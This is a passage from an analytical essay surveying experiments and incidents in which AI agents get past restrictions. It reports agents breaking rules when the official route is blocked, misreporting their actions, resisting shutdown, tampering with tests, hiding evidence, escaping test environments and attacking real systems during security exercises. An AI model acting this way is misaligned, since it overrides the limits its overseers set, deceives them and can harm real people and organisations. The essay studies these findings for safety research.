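| As baseline, but the policy is vague | 14 | 6.7% |
| As baseline, but success is critical | 4 | 1.9% |
| Success is critical, with existential framing | 3 | 1.4% |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 | 8.1% |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 | 0.5% |
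| Shortcut forbidden, official route doesn't work | 37 | 17.6% |

Blocking the official route added 15.7 percentage points to the baseline, permission added 6.2 and a vague policy added 4.8. Critical stakes made no difference. Making a permitted shortcut useless lowered its use by 7.6 points.

The 5.1% figure combines very different situations. In 18 of the 86 cases, the agent had permission and so did not circumvent a safeguard. Agents took the shortcut in 17 of the 840 runs (2.0%) where the policy clearly forbade it and the official route worked. Nearly half of the 86 cases came from one variant, in which no permitted plan could finish the job.

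Gemini 3 Flash took the shortcut in 17.3% of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7%, and together they accounted for 57 of the 86 cases. The other eight models averaged 2.2%, and two of them, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, never took it. Three tasks (the cloud budget, the software rollout and the analysis) accounted for 73 of the cases. Newer models have since overtaken all ten, so these percentages are a poor guide to how often current agents would take the shortcut.

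### What a blocked route changes

When the official route was open, agents finished 98.9% of the jobs, nearly always by that route, so the shortcut could add little. When the official route failed, no permitted plan could finish the job, so the shortcut was worth the full value of finishing it. Similarly, a cap's shadow price rises when a cap that barely affected the work is tightened until it stops most of it. The rate of circumvention rose when the official route failed, as the argument from plan search predicts.

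The rise is too small for a system that cares only about finishing. Such a system would take any shortcut it found and expected to work, but in more than 80% of the blocked runs the agents did not take the shortcut. In one pair of runs, scaling down services still left the platform team 500 credits short. GLM-5.1 moved the credits from another team and wrote that finance could reconcile the transfer later. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished. Something evidently counted against the transfer for GPT-5.5, so the sixth premise failed in that run.

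Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no effect from critical stakes, but they raised the stakes only where the official route still worked. Making a job more important gives an agent no reason to break a rule if it can finish the job honestly, so the null result may not hold when the official route is blocked. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) describes a case that combined critical stakes with a blocked route. With no compliant option left, the agent refused to continue when nothing was urgent, but under time pressure it began to treat the restriction as negotiable.

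The comparison between useful and useless shortcuts holds permission fixed, so it is good evidence that agents choose these actions for what they achieve. But it has a similar gap, because the action was allowed in both variants. A closer test of circumvention would compare a forbidden shortcut that helps with a forbidden one that does not.

Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, came closer to that test and found much less. At the UK AI Security Institute, they collected more than 600,000 responses from 23 models in 11 settings. In one setting, an assistant picks out important chat messages for a chief executive and could suppress a message recommending that the assistant be discontinued. They varied 12 things, including whether the unsanctioned action would achieve its purpose. Whether the action would work had only a small effect, which they take as some evidence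 that consequences do not strongly drive this behaviour. However, the models may have missed this information, since the paper notes that the settings often only hinted at it but described threats and conflicts over several paragraphs.

In *Instrumental Choices*, three language models reviewed the records of the 86 cases and confirmed that the agent had taken a shortcut in 83. In 74 of those, the agent had tried the official route first, and in 69 it had opened the policy or another document that set the limit. Some agents then gave a false account of what they had done. One described a transfer as "finance-approved" when finance had never approved it.

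The researchers also ran a small follow-up with the two Gemini models on the three tasks that had produced the most cases. With the official route blocked, the models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Reminding them to report obstacles, stating the task's specific limit in the prompt, and providing an approved way to record that the job was stuck each reduced this to 4 of 18. In Carlsmith's terms, the last change raised the value of the best permitted option by letting the agent finish honestly. Most of the improvement came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, and with only 18 runs per condition, the sizes of the effects are uncertain.

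Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues are cautious about what their tasks can show, because the runs lasted at most half an hour and had no live users or lasting consequences. They also placed a working shortcut in every workspace, so an agent had to notice it rather than invent it. This makes the experiment a weak test of the premise about search. The effect of blocking the official route depends on how each task was built, because the agent also had to be able to get past that particular block. A shortcut that took more skill would presumably have lowered the 17.6%.

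### Goals that conflict with a rule

Every task in *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) is like the blocked variant. The benchmark has 97 scenarios set in seven invented organizations. In each one, the best permitted outcome falls slightly short of the agent's goal, which the agent can fully reach only by breaking a rule. For example, one payment in a batch lacks a required signature. Approvers are away, and no tool lets the agent ask for an exception, so its only compliant choice is to stop and report.

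The experiments tested 12 open-weight models over 13,968 runs. Agents broke a rule 32.2% of the time when it appeared in an internal document, and 4.7% of the time when the user stated it in the instructions. Overlooking the document does not explain the difference. In a further set of runs that pressed agents to finish, 98.3% of violations came from agents that had the rule on their screen before they first used a work tool. In a sample that a language model reviewed, 89% of the agents that broke a documented rule had first written it down.

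Many of these agents seem to have treated the user's own words as a strong reason not to circumvent a safeguard, and the organization's rules as only a weak one. This is a problem for real safeguards because an approval procedure is usually in a document that the user neither wrote nor mentions.

The averages combine two very different groups of models. Without the added pressure, six models broke documented rules in 50% to 66% of runs and the other six in 0.5% to 6.2%, so none was near the average of 32.2%. Models in the first group broke rules even when the only gain was completing the last part of a mostly finished job. The choice of model therefore explains much more of the variation here than how much the agent would lose by following the rule.

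In *ImpossibleBench* (2025), Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini took existing programming tasks, each with a written specification and a set of tests, and altered the tests to contradict the specification. In one version they changed a single expected answer, and in another they added a test that conflicted with an existing one. They told agents to follow the specification, not to modify the tests, and to stop if the tests were wrong, so an agent could pass only by violating its instructions.

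GPT-5 passed 76% of the altered software-repair tasks with one changed answer and 54% of those with conflicting tests, but only 2.9% of short programming puzzles with one changed answer. On puzzles with conflicting tests, its pass rate fell from 92% under loose instructions to 1% under instructions to stop and explain the problem, while o3's fell from over 85% to 33%. Even the loosest instructions forbade changing the tests, so the drop came from telling the agent what to do instead.

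Letting agents end a run by asking for a person also reduced cheating here. On the conflicting repair tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. All eight models in the study date from 2025 or earlier and are now outdated. The general effect is more likely to hold for newer models than the exact percentages, since the later Gemini trial found something similar.

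*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) studied the easier situation, in which an honest solution always exists. Across 13 models, also mostly outdated, the share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Models with rates near zero exploited more on harder versions of the tasks. Thaman suggests that their training suppresses exploits only while the honest solution is manageable, which would fit the effect of blocking the official route. Removing easy opportunities from the environment cut exploits by about 88% without lowering the success rate.

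Harder tasks don't always lead to more cheating. Zhong and colleagues found that agents cheated more on impossible versions of easy tasks than on impossible versions of hard ones. They suggest that an agent may need to understand a complicated program even to cheat on it. A hard task can make circumvention more attractive but also harder to carry out.

### The dispute over shutdown

In the most widely discussed experiment of this kind, which Thorstad describes, Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a list of mathematics problems, then warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. A model counted as resisting shutdown if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

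Nothing in that version told the models to accept shutdown. After the researchers added an instruction to comply, GPT-5 resisted 0% of the time and o3 2%, but Grok 4 still resisted 72% of the time. Grok 4's rate fell only to 67% when the researchers told it that shutdown mattered even if it interrupted the task, but fell to 2% when they told it that shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

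Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind examined a similar set-up in 2025 by reading the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model had been told both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and could not tell which instruction took priority. When the researchers made clear that allowing the shutdown did, it complied in all 1,000 runs, and o3 and o4-mini complied in all of theirs. The models complied just as reliably when told that a newer model would replace them, and they also complied when the shutdown came after the task was finished. Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that unclear instructions explained the behaviour better than a survival drive did.

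A member of Schlatter's team replied that the team had never claimed the models had a survival drive, and that both sides attributed much of the resistance to something like a drive to complete the task. The remaining disagreement about the results is narrow, and concerns the reply's claim that the DeepMind wording did not bring resistance to zero in every model the team tested.

Others disagreed about what the finding means. One critic said that a system that prevents its shutdown to finish a task is doing exactly what instrumental convergence predicts. One of the DeepMind researchers replied by distinguishing a narrow form of self-preservation, in which a model avoids shutdown because it would interrupt the current task, from a general tendency to preserve itself across tasks. He thought the experiment gave no extra evidence for the general tendency.

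I think both are right, but about different claims. The argument from plan search depends only on the narrow one. Omohundro's chess robot had no wish to survive either, and his argument predicts that models will comply once the task is over, as they did. An unclear instruction is one way an objective can end up with nothing that counts against circumvention. Arguments about a lasting threat from AI systems require more than this, and the results with clarified instructions are reassuring on that question.

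How reassuring this result is depends on whether people can name every restriction in advance. One critic expected an instruction about shutdown to stop models from preventing shutdown, but not from using other unwanted means that happen to help. Rajamanoharan and Nanda did not claim that their wording would work in other settings.

Thorstad adds that the single mathematics task involved no significant harm, and that resistance to clear instructions came largely from one model. He reads most of the results for the other 12 models as possible evidence against widespread resistance. That reading is fair for the runs with clear instructions but less fair for the first version, where two of those 12 resisted in nearly nine out of ten runs or more. All of these models are now outdated.

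*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) tested whether models bypass restrictions because instructions are unclear or because they disregard rules. It put three models in 100 situations where a file they were trying to change was read-only. When the restriction wasn't explained, they bypassed it in 87% to 94% of cases, perhaps because they took it for a fault. When a rule explicitly prohibited this, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro never did it, but Kimi K3 still did in 13 cases. In at least one of those, it acknowledged the rule and then reasoned that it needed a way around it.

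### How much depends on the prompt

InstrumentalEval is a set of 76 written scenarios about behaviour such as evading shutdown, making copies of oneself or hiding actions from overseers. The model being tested describes what it would do, and another model judges the answer. The tested model doesn't carry out its proposals, so the scenarios measure only what models propose.

Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, added one of two short endings to each prompt. The first told the model to prioritize completing its objective without interruption and to preserve its ability to act. The second told it to be open and comply with human overrides. The instruction-trained 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model showed instrumental-convergence tendencies in 81.7% of its answers with the first ending and 2.8% with the second. For the same model before instruction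 training, the rate fell less, from 60.0% to 25.4%.

Hoscilowicz compares the two endings but gives no rate for the unaltered prompts, so the study doesn't show what the models do by default. It does show that a percentage from such a benchmark is hard to interpret without knowing the prompt. The larger trained models were slightly easier to restrain than the smaller ones, which is some evidence against control weakening as capability grows. However, Qwen3 is now outdated, and a sentence that restrains a written answer may be less effective on an agent whose permitted plans have just failed.

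Prompts similarly influence agents that use tools. In March 2026, Hopman and colleagues tested agents for scheming, which they defined as covertly pursuing misaligned goals. Their realistic scenarios gave the agents chances to preserve themselves, gain resources or protect their goals. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues report that the agents seldom schemed, but that short passages encouraging them to act with more agency had a large effect.

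Krakovna, Lindner and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity*, used a more realistic setting, placing coding tasks in Google's own research software. Gemini models showed no unprompted scheming, but they sometimes schemed or attempted sabotage when the prompt gave them a hidden goal or encouraged them to be more goal-directed. These results suggest that models often lack the strong focus on a goal that the argument assumes, but that a prompt writer can induce it.

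Researchers can also raise the rates without meaning to. Järviniemi and colleagues usually saw no unsanctioned behaviour in the first versions of their settings, so they revised the settings until some appeared. They compared how often it occurred under different conditions and placed little weight on the absolute rates. The largest effects came from giving the model a goal, making that goal conflict with people's goals, and adding instructions about how independently to act or about avoiding actions people would disapprove of. More capable models were somewhat more sensitive to conflicts of goals. Part of that trend has a harmless explanation, because some Claude models were counted as disobeying when they asked the user to clarify a purchase before sending an email about it.

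### What changed during training

Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, used the InstrumentalEval scenarios to follow the open model OLMo-3-7B-Think through its training. Its developers published versions from many stages. The model first learned from example answers, then from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

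| Stage of training | Answers judged to show the behaviour |
|---|---|
| After example answers | 25.0% |
| After pairs of answers | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final version | 11.8% |

The rate therefore rose before reinforcement learning began, peaked early in it and ended at less than half its starting level. The rate for a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family also fell overall, from 35.5% to 22.4%, though the researchers did not test its intermediate versions.

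This counts against the claim that reinforcement learning always strengthens such tendencies, as does vigji's failure to find growing reward-seeking in Olmo 3. It is weaker evidence about agents, because a checker for mathematics or code gives a model little reason to gain resources or avoid shutdown, whereas training on long tasks full of obstacles might. Thaman's results suggest that reinforcement learning does increase exploits, at least in one pair of models built on the same base. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose further training consisted of reinforcement learning, exploited its tasks in 13.9% of runs, compared with 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3, whose further training relied mainly on examples. Their further training also differed in other ways, so reinforcement learning may not be the whole cause.

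The OLMo-3 percentages are also rough. A second judge agreed with the first on only 69% of answers on average, and 55% at the peak. The direction of the final change is more certain, because the two judges agreed on 88% of the final version's answers. The researchers cut off every response at 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words. If the later versions reasoned longer, some of their answers may have been cut off before reaching a plan, which would make the decline look larger than it was.

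### More samples, longer reasoning and longer tasks

Few experiments with language-model agents have directly tested whether a wider search leads to more circumvention, and those that did used small searches.

*On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents that generate several candidate actions at each step, and a second model picks the one that seems to make the most progress. A reviewing model checked 2,300 successful attempts for exploits and flagged 0.9% of those made without selection and 0.7% of those made with it. It flagged 9 attempts when agents generated four candidates per step and 4 attempts when they generated eight, so the number of flagged exploits did not grow with more search.

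This is mildly reassuring, but eight candidates are too few to test the statistical argument. An action the model proposes once in 1,000 times would appear among eight candidates less than 1% of the time. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that selection can only return what the model already produces.

Longer reasoning has not raised the rate either. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Low Reasoning Effort Is Enough for Routine Office Work by Language-Model Agents*, gave two versions of GPT-5.6 a target that they could reach only with a forbidden tool. The agents never used it in 840 runs, split between the lowest and highest reasoning settings compared. But in all but 30 runs, the agent never learned that the tool would count towards the target, or learned too late to benefit. The highest setting also added little reasoning, with a median of fewer than 500 reasoning tokens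 per run. The rule was also in the prompt, where the agents in *Unfinished-Bench* respected rules most.

More reasoning can even help, because it gives a model more time to take a rule's purpose into account as well as to find a way around the rule. In a small trial in *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026), an instruction to pursue profit shifted o4-mini's decisions by about 20 percentage points at low reasoning effort but only 3 at high effort. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) reports mixed results for models partly trained to exploit rewards. Step-by-step reasoning strengthened the internal signals associated with exploiting in Llama and Falcon models, but not consistently in Qwen models.

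Persistence has a clearer effect. Lee and colleagues told agents to see the task through and sent them back to work up to six times if they stopped early. Violations of documented rules rose from 32.2% to 43.6%, and violations of rules stated by the user rose from 4.7% to 8.5%. The median number of tool calls also rose, from 22 to 41, but the instruction to finish apparently mattered more than the extra searching, perhaps because it lowered the value of stopping early. Half of the added violations happened before the agent had received any reminder, and violations hardly changed when the researchers sent agents back to work with only a neutral notice.

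In *ImpossibleBench*, letting agents submit several times, with feedback on the failures, increased cheating on the conflicting repair tasks from 33% to 38% on average. Honest success on the normal tasks rose from 80% to 83%. Thaman also found more exploits when agents had to complete longer chains of linked tasks.

Some of that increase may come from learning. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had agents play ten word games in a row. The agents could remember earlier games and had a way to find the hidden answer. Those that cheated often needed several games to discover how, but after cheating once they almost always did it again. Two of the five models never cheated. An agent that starts each test with an empty memory has to rediscover the exploit, so short separate tests could understate how often the same agent would cheat over weeks in one workplace.

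## Incidents in real use and testing

Researchers built the obstacles in these experiments on purpose, but developers and outside evaluators have also found agents getting past restrictions that nobody had set up to test obedience.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four groups of such cases. In these cases, Claude, the company's family of models, ran commands on a server by exploiting a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed data that required a token or a fee, or got around the limits of its tool for fetching web pages. In most of them, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

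According to the Ukrainian news article *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026), the cases were found in a review of model activity that began in July. The agents had been looking for information online. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies, which Anthropic notified. The company describes the real-world impact as minimal and considers the cases much less severe than the break-ins it reported in July and September. Even so, it has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it is confident it can control its agents.

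To judge what such a case shows about plan search, it helps to know whether the restriction was blocking the task, whether anyone had stated it clearly, whether the model showed that it was aware of it, and how many runs there were in total, which is needed to calculate a rate.

Anthropic's four groups of cases differ on the first question. A fee or a limited tool blocks an agent from data it is trying to get, but a form usually doesn't. One of the forms was a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police, which is hard to see as a way past anything. On the second question, the terms of a paywall are fairly clear, but an agent may take a limit in its tools for a fault, as models often did with unexplained read-only files. A list of cases can't give a rate, because it doesn't show how often Claude met the same obstacles and stopped.

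### Attacks on real systems during security tests

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had exploited a previously unknown flaw to escape an isolated test environment and then broken into Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform. In response, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, as Fortune (2026) reported, and found three incidents. The review had missed some transcripts, and a fourth incident turned up in August. In September, Anthropic reported that a scan of about 481 million transcripts had found nothing else as severe.

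OpenAI's models had to break through a working barrier, but in Anthropic's incidents the barrier was missing. Each of these took place in a "capture the flag" exercise, where a model tries to retrieve a secret from a practice target. Claude was told in its prompts that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. The prompts did not specify which systems were part of the exercise.

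| Model | Runs | What it did | How it treated the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published malicious code that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target | Recognised that the company was real, but assumed it was part of the exercise |
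| Internal research model | 1 | Broke into unrelated accounts | Decided that it was on a replica of the internet, and stopped when it realised its mistake |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Broke into outside systems | Did so after failing to abort the task |

The incident in the last row resembles the experiments in which agents cheated less when they had an approved way to report that they were stuck. But Anthropic has examined this incident less closely than the others, and it involved an early version of an older model.

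In July, Anthropic called the first three incidents closer to operational failures because Claude kept describing the internet as simulated. By September, it thought it had relied too heavily on Claude's stated beliefs. It now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on, and recklessness, a readiness to keep pursuing the task even when that could cause harm. It found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise or tried to hide what they had done.

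The three incidents from the first review involved six runs, or about 1 in 23,500. The rate was much higher when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own capture-the-flag test on Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%. With so few runs, the underlying rate could plausibly be between 11% and 35%.

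The second rate is almost 5,000 times the first, but they measure different things. AISI tested a single model and deliberately enabled internet access, which was its standard practice at the time. Anthropic's total covers many models and includes runs in which Claude could have reached the internet but may never have tried. The larger figure is the better guide to what Mythos 5 would do on such a task with internet access. Neither is a good guide to ordinary use, because in both sets of tests the models were asked to carry out an attack and ran without the safeguards that block cyberattacks in released products.

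Anthropic later rebuilt parts of these situations as simulations, including an exercise whose only solution lay outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs of this exercise, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. As in the office tasks, the permitted route was blocked, but the rate of harmful behavior was much higher. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. Since they were right, the 30% may overstate how often they would act this way against a real target.

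Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes another check, this one of recent internal evaluations of unreleased models. In tests run inside the company's own isolation software, monitors found no case of a model breaking out to reach forbidden outside resources. They did find models exploiting mistakes in how staff had set up the isolation, though no outside system was compromised. At Anthropic, there is thus better evidence of agents exploiting gaps in barriers than of agents breaking barriers that work. The company has also added a classifier that blocks an attempted escape, ends the task and alerts a person.

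### Cheating on capability tests

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports how often models did something milder. METR, which evaluates AI systems, was measuring how well models could write software and do AI research when it noticed some of them getting impossibly high scores by tampering with the scoring code or finding the stored answers. Such "reward hacking" is specification gaming, and it is also circumvention when the model disables a check on its work.

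OpenAI's o3 did this in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, one of METR's two sets of tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on the other set, RE-Bench, which implies a rate of at least 30%, and on one task there o3 eventually did it in every run. METR suggests the rates may differ because the model could see the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, or because the tasks were harder or the surrounding software was different. Differences in the range of possible scores may also contribute. HCAST scores are capped at 1, so a model that can do the task honestly gains nothing by cheating, whereas METR found many of its RE-Bench cases by looking for abnormally high scores.

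These rates are probably too low. METR compared its two methods of finding suspicious runs, an AI monitor and a search for unusually high scores, on an older Claude model. Together they found five real cases, but the monitor missed one and the score search missed two. METR also counted some doubtful cases as reward hacking. On one task, for example, o3 often wrote code to read an answer file that did not exist.

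To test whether clearer instructions reduce cheating, METR tried four additions to the prompt for one task, with 20 runs each, and recorded how often o3's first response contained a plan to cheat. According to the results reproduced in MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), the rate was 80% (16 runs) with the original prompt and 95% (19 runs) when the prompt asked for methods the designer probably intended. The increase could easily be chance, but there is no sign of the large drop we would expect if o3 had cheated because it misunderstood the task. The rate was still 70% when the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences.

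METR also asked o3 ten times whether one of its cheating plans followed the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, it consistently answered that its actions did follow the user's intention.

People who took the same tests were paid for high scores, and METR knows of only one who cheated the way the models did. The comparison isn't exact, because people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and a few used them. Still, most of them evidently cared about something besides their scores. o3 is now well out of date, so its cheating rates matter less than the contrast between the two sets of tasks.

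### Exceeding permissions in other work

Developers' safety reports describe similar behaviour outside security exercises. In its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that the model appeared to be its best-aligned release so far, but that it sometimes took concerning actions "to work around obstacles to task success". Anthropic also warned that the model's greater skill made it better at getting around restrictions. A newer model could therefore succeed more often than an older one even if it tries less often.

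*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the same model's system card (the safety document released with a model), reports that fewer than 0.01% of completions (single model responses) in Anthropic's monitoring involved circumventing a restriction. The share in which agents gave extra permissions to helper agents they had started was also below 0.01%.

A long task can take hundreds of completions. If the rate were exactly 0.01% per completion and cases were independent, a task of 200 completions would have about a 2% chance of including at least one case. Real cases probably cluster in the few tasks where something blocks the work, so a smaller share of tasks would include any, but the rate within those tasks would be higher. Comparing the 0.01% rate with the 17.6% for blocked office tasks would require counting only the completions in which a restriction was blocking the work.

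Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, sent emails without authorisation and took risky steps in coding tasks without asking anyone, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on that model nevertheless concludes that it has no dangerous coherent goals of its own, only limited misalignment that depends on context. Both can be true if the model took these actions only because they were the next steps in finishing its task.

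Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports another case involving Opus 4.6. During BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, the model sometimes worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers. It had plainly identified the test, but that doesn't show whether it regarded the answers as off limits, since encryption is an obstacle and not a written rule.

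Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery* describes two cases from a 2026 METR report in which AI systems broke explicit restrictions. An internal OpenAI model, told to use particular software, did the task without it and then added code to erase the evidence. An Anthropic agent exploited a loophole after its user had told it not to cheat or use workarounds. Erasing the evidence is a stronger sign that the OpenAI model knew it was disobeying than any answer to a later question, because it had a reason to hide what it did only if it knew what it was supposed to do. According to Futurism, METR's researchers did not yet see the cases as a reason for alarm.

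### Telling the explanations apart

An agent that gets past a restriction may have identified it as an obstacle to its goal and removed it, as a means-ends planner does. It may also be repeating a habit that earned reward in training, or it may have misread its instructions or made some other mistake. Most incident reports fit several of these explanations.

Anthropic's September investigation also used resampling, in which researchers restarted a model partway through the recorded run, edited the evidence it could see, and checked whether it acted differently. Opus 4.7 went ahead with the attack far less often when researchers added hints that nobody had authorised it. A misunderstanding about the scope of the exercise therefore explains much of that incident, though the model was reckless in almost never checking the scope.

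For Mythos 5, by contrast, stronger signs that it was on the real internet made it more likely to mention possible harm but had little effect on what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Ordinary misreading doesn't explain this well, because it should not depend so much on whether the model has a task to finish. Separate copies of the model were much more likely to recognise a real system when they saw the same tool outputs without the rest of the task.

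Anthropic also found several places where Mythos 5 came across such signs and reasoned that its plan would succeed either way, in a simulation or on the real internet. A planner would reason this way if only success counted. But the model stopped when it had proof, so harm to real systems apparently counted for something. Training may have given it a rule against attacking real targets, and the easiest way past the rule may have been to conclude that the targets weren't real. In that case, the nearest unblocked strategy would have been a belief rather than an action. Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal activity supports this only weakly. It suggests that the model's statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state.

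In the original run, the internal research model stopped its attack as soon as it realised that the internet was real. When researchers resampled from the transcript, it usually carried on. The outcome of a single run, good or bad, can be luck.

METR tried clearer prompts on one task, and the results are evidence that o3 hadn't misread the instructions there. Plain error remains likely in another task, which allowed only a small set of operations. o3 often used forbidden operations and scored well, and METR couldn't tell whether the model had learned to ignore the rule or had just forgotten it.

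METR favours training as the explanation. Its tests give a model no actual reward, so it thinks the cheating is a habit from similar training tasks that did. The search for an answer file that didn't exist seems to support this, but a planner that wrongly believed the file existed would also have looked for it. Anthropic searched its training records for the source of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and found no single cause. Examples appeared during reinforcement learning but did not become more common as it went on, which is evidence against the training tasks directly rewarding them. More alignment training reduced the bias. *Anthropic's sandbox just touched the real internet* (claudenews, 2026), an anonymous commentary, says the company's guess about the October cases is that generous rewards taught agents to treat finding a workaround as success.

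If that guess is right, habit and means-ends reasoning are hard to tell apart, because the habit would be to look for whatever gets the job done. They should still differ when a workaround stops being useful, because a planner should drop it, while a habit should persist for a time. *Instrumental Choices* made that comparison with permitted shortcuts, and agents mostly dropped the useless ones. Developers could do the same with a real incident by resampling it with one change, so that just before acting, the model learns that getting past the restriction won't help it finish the task.
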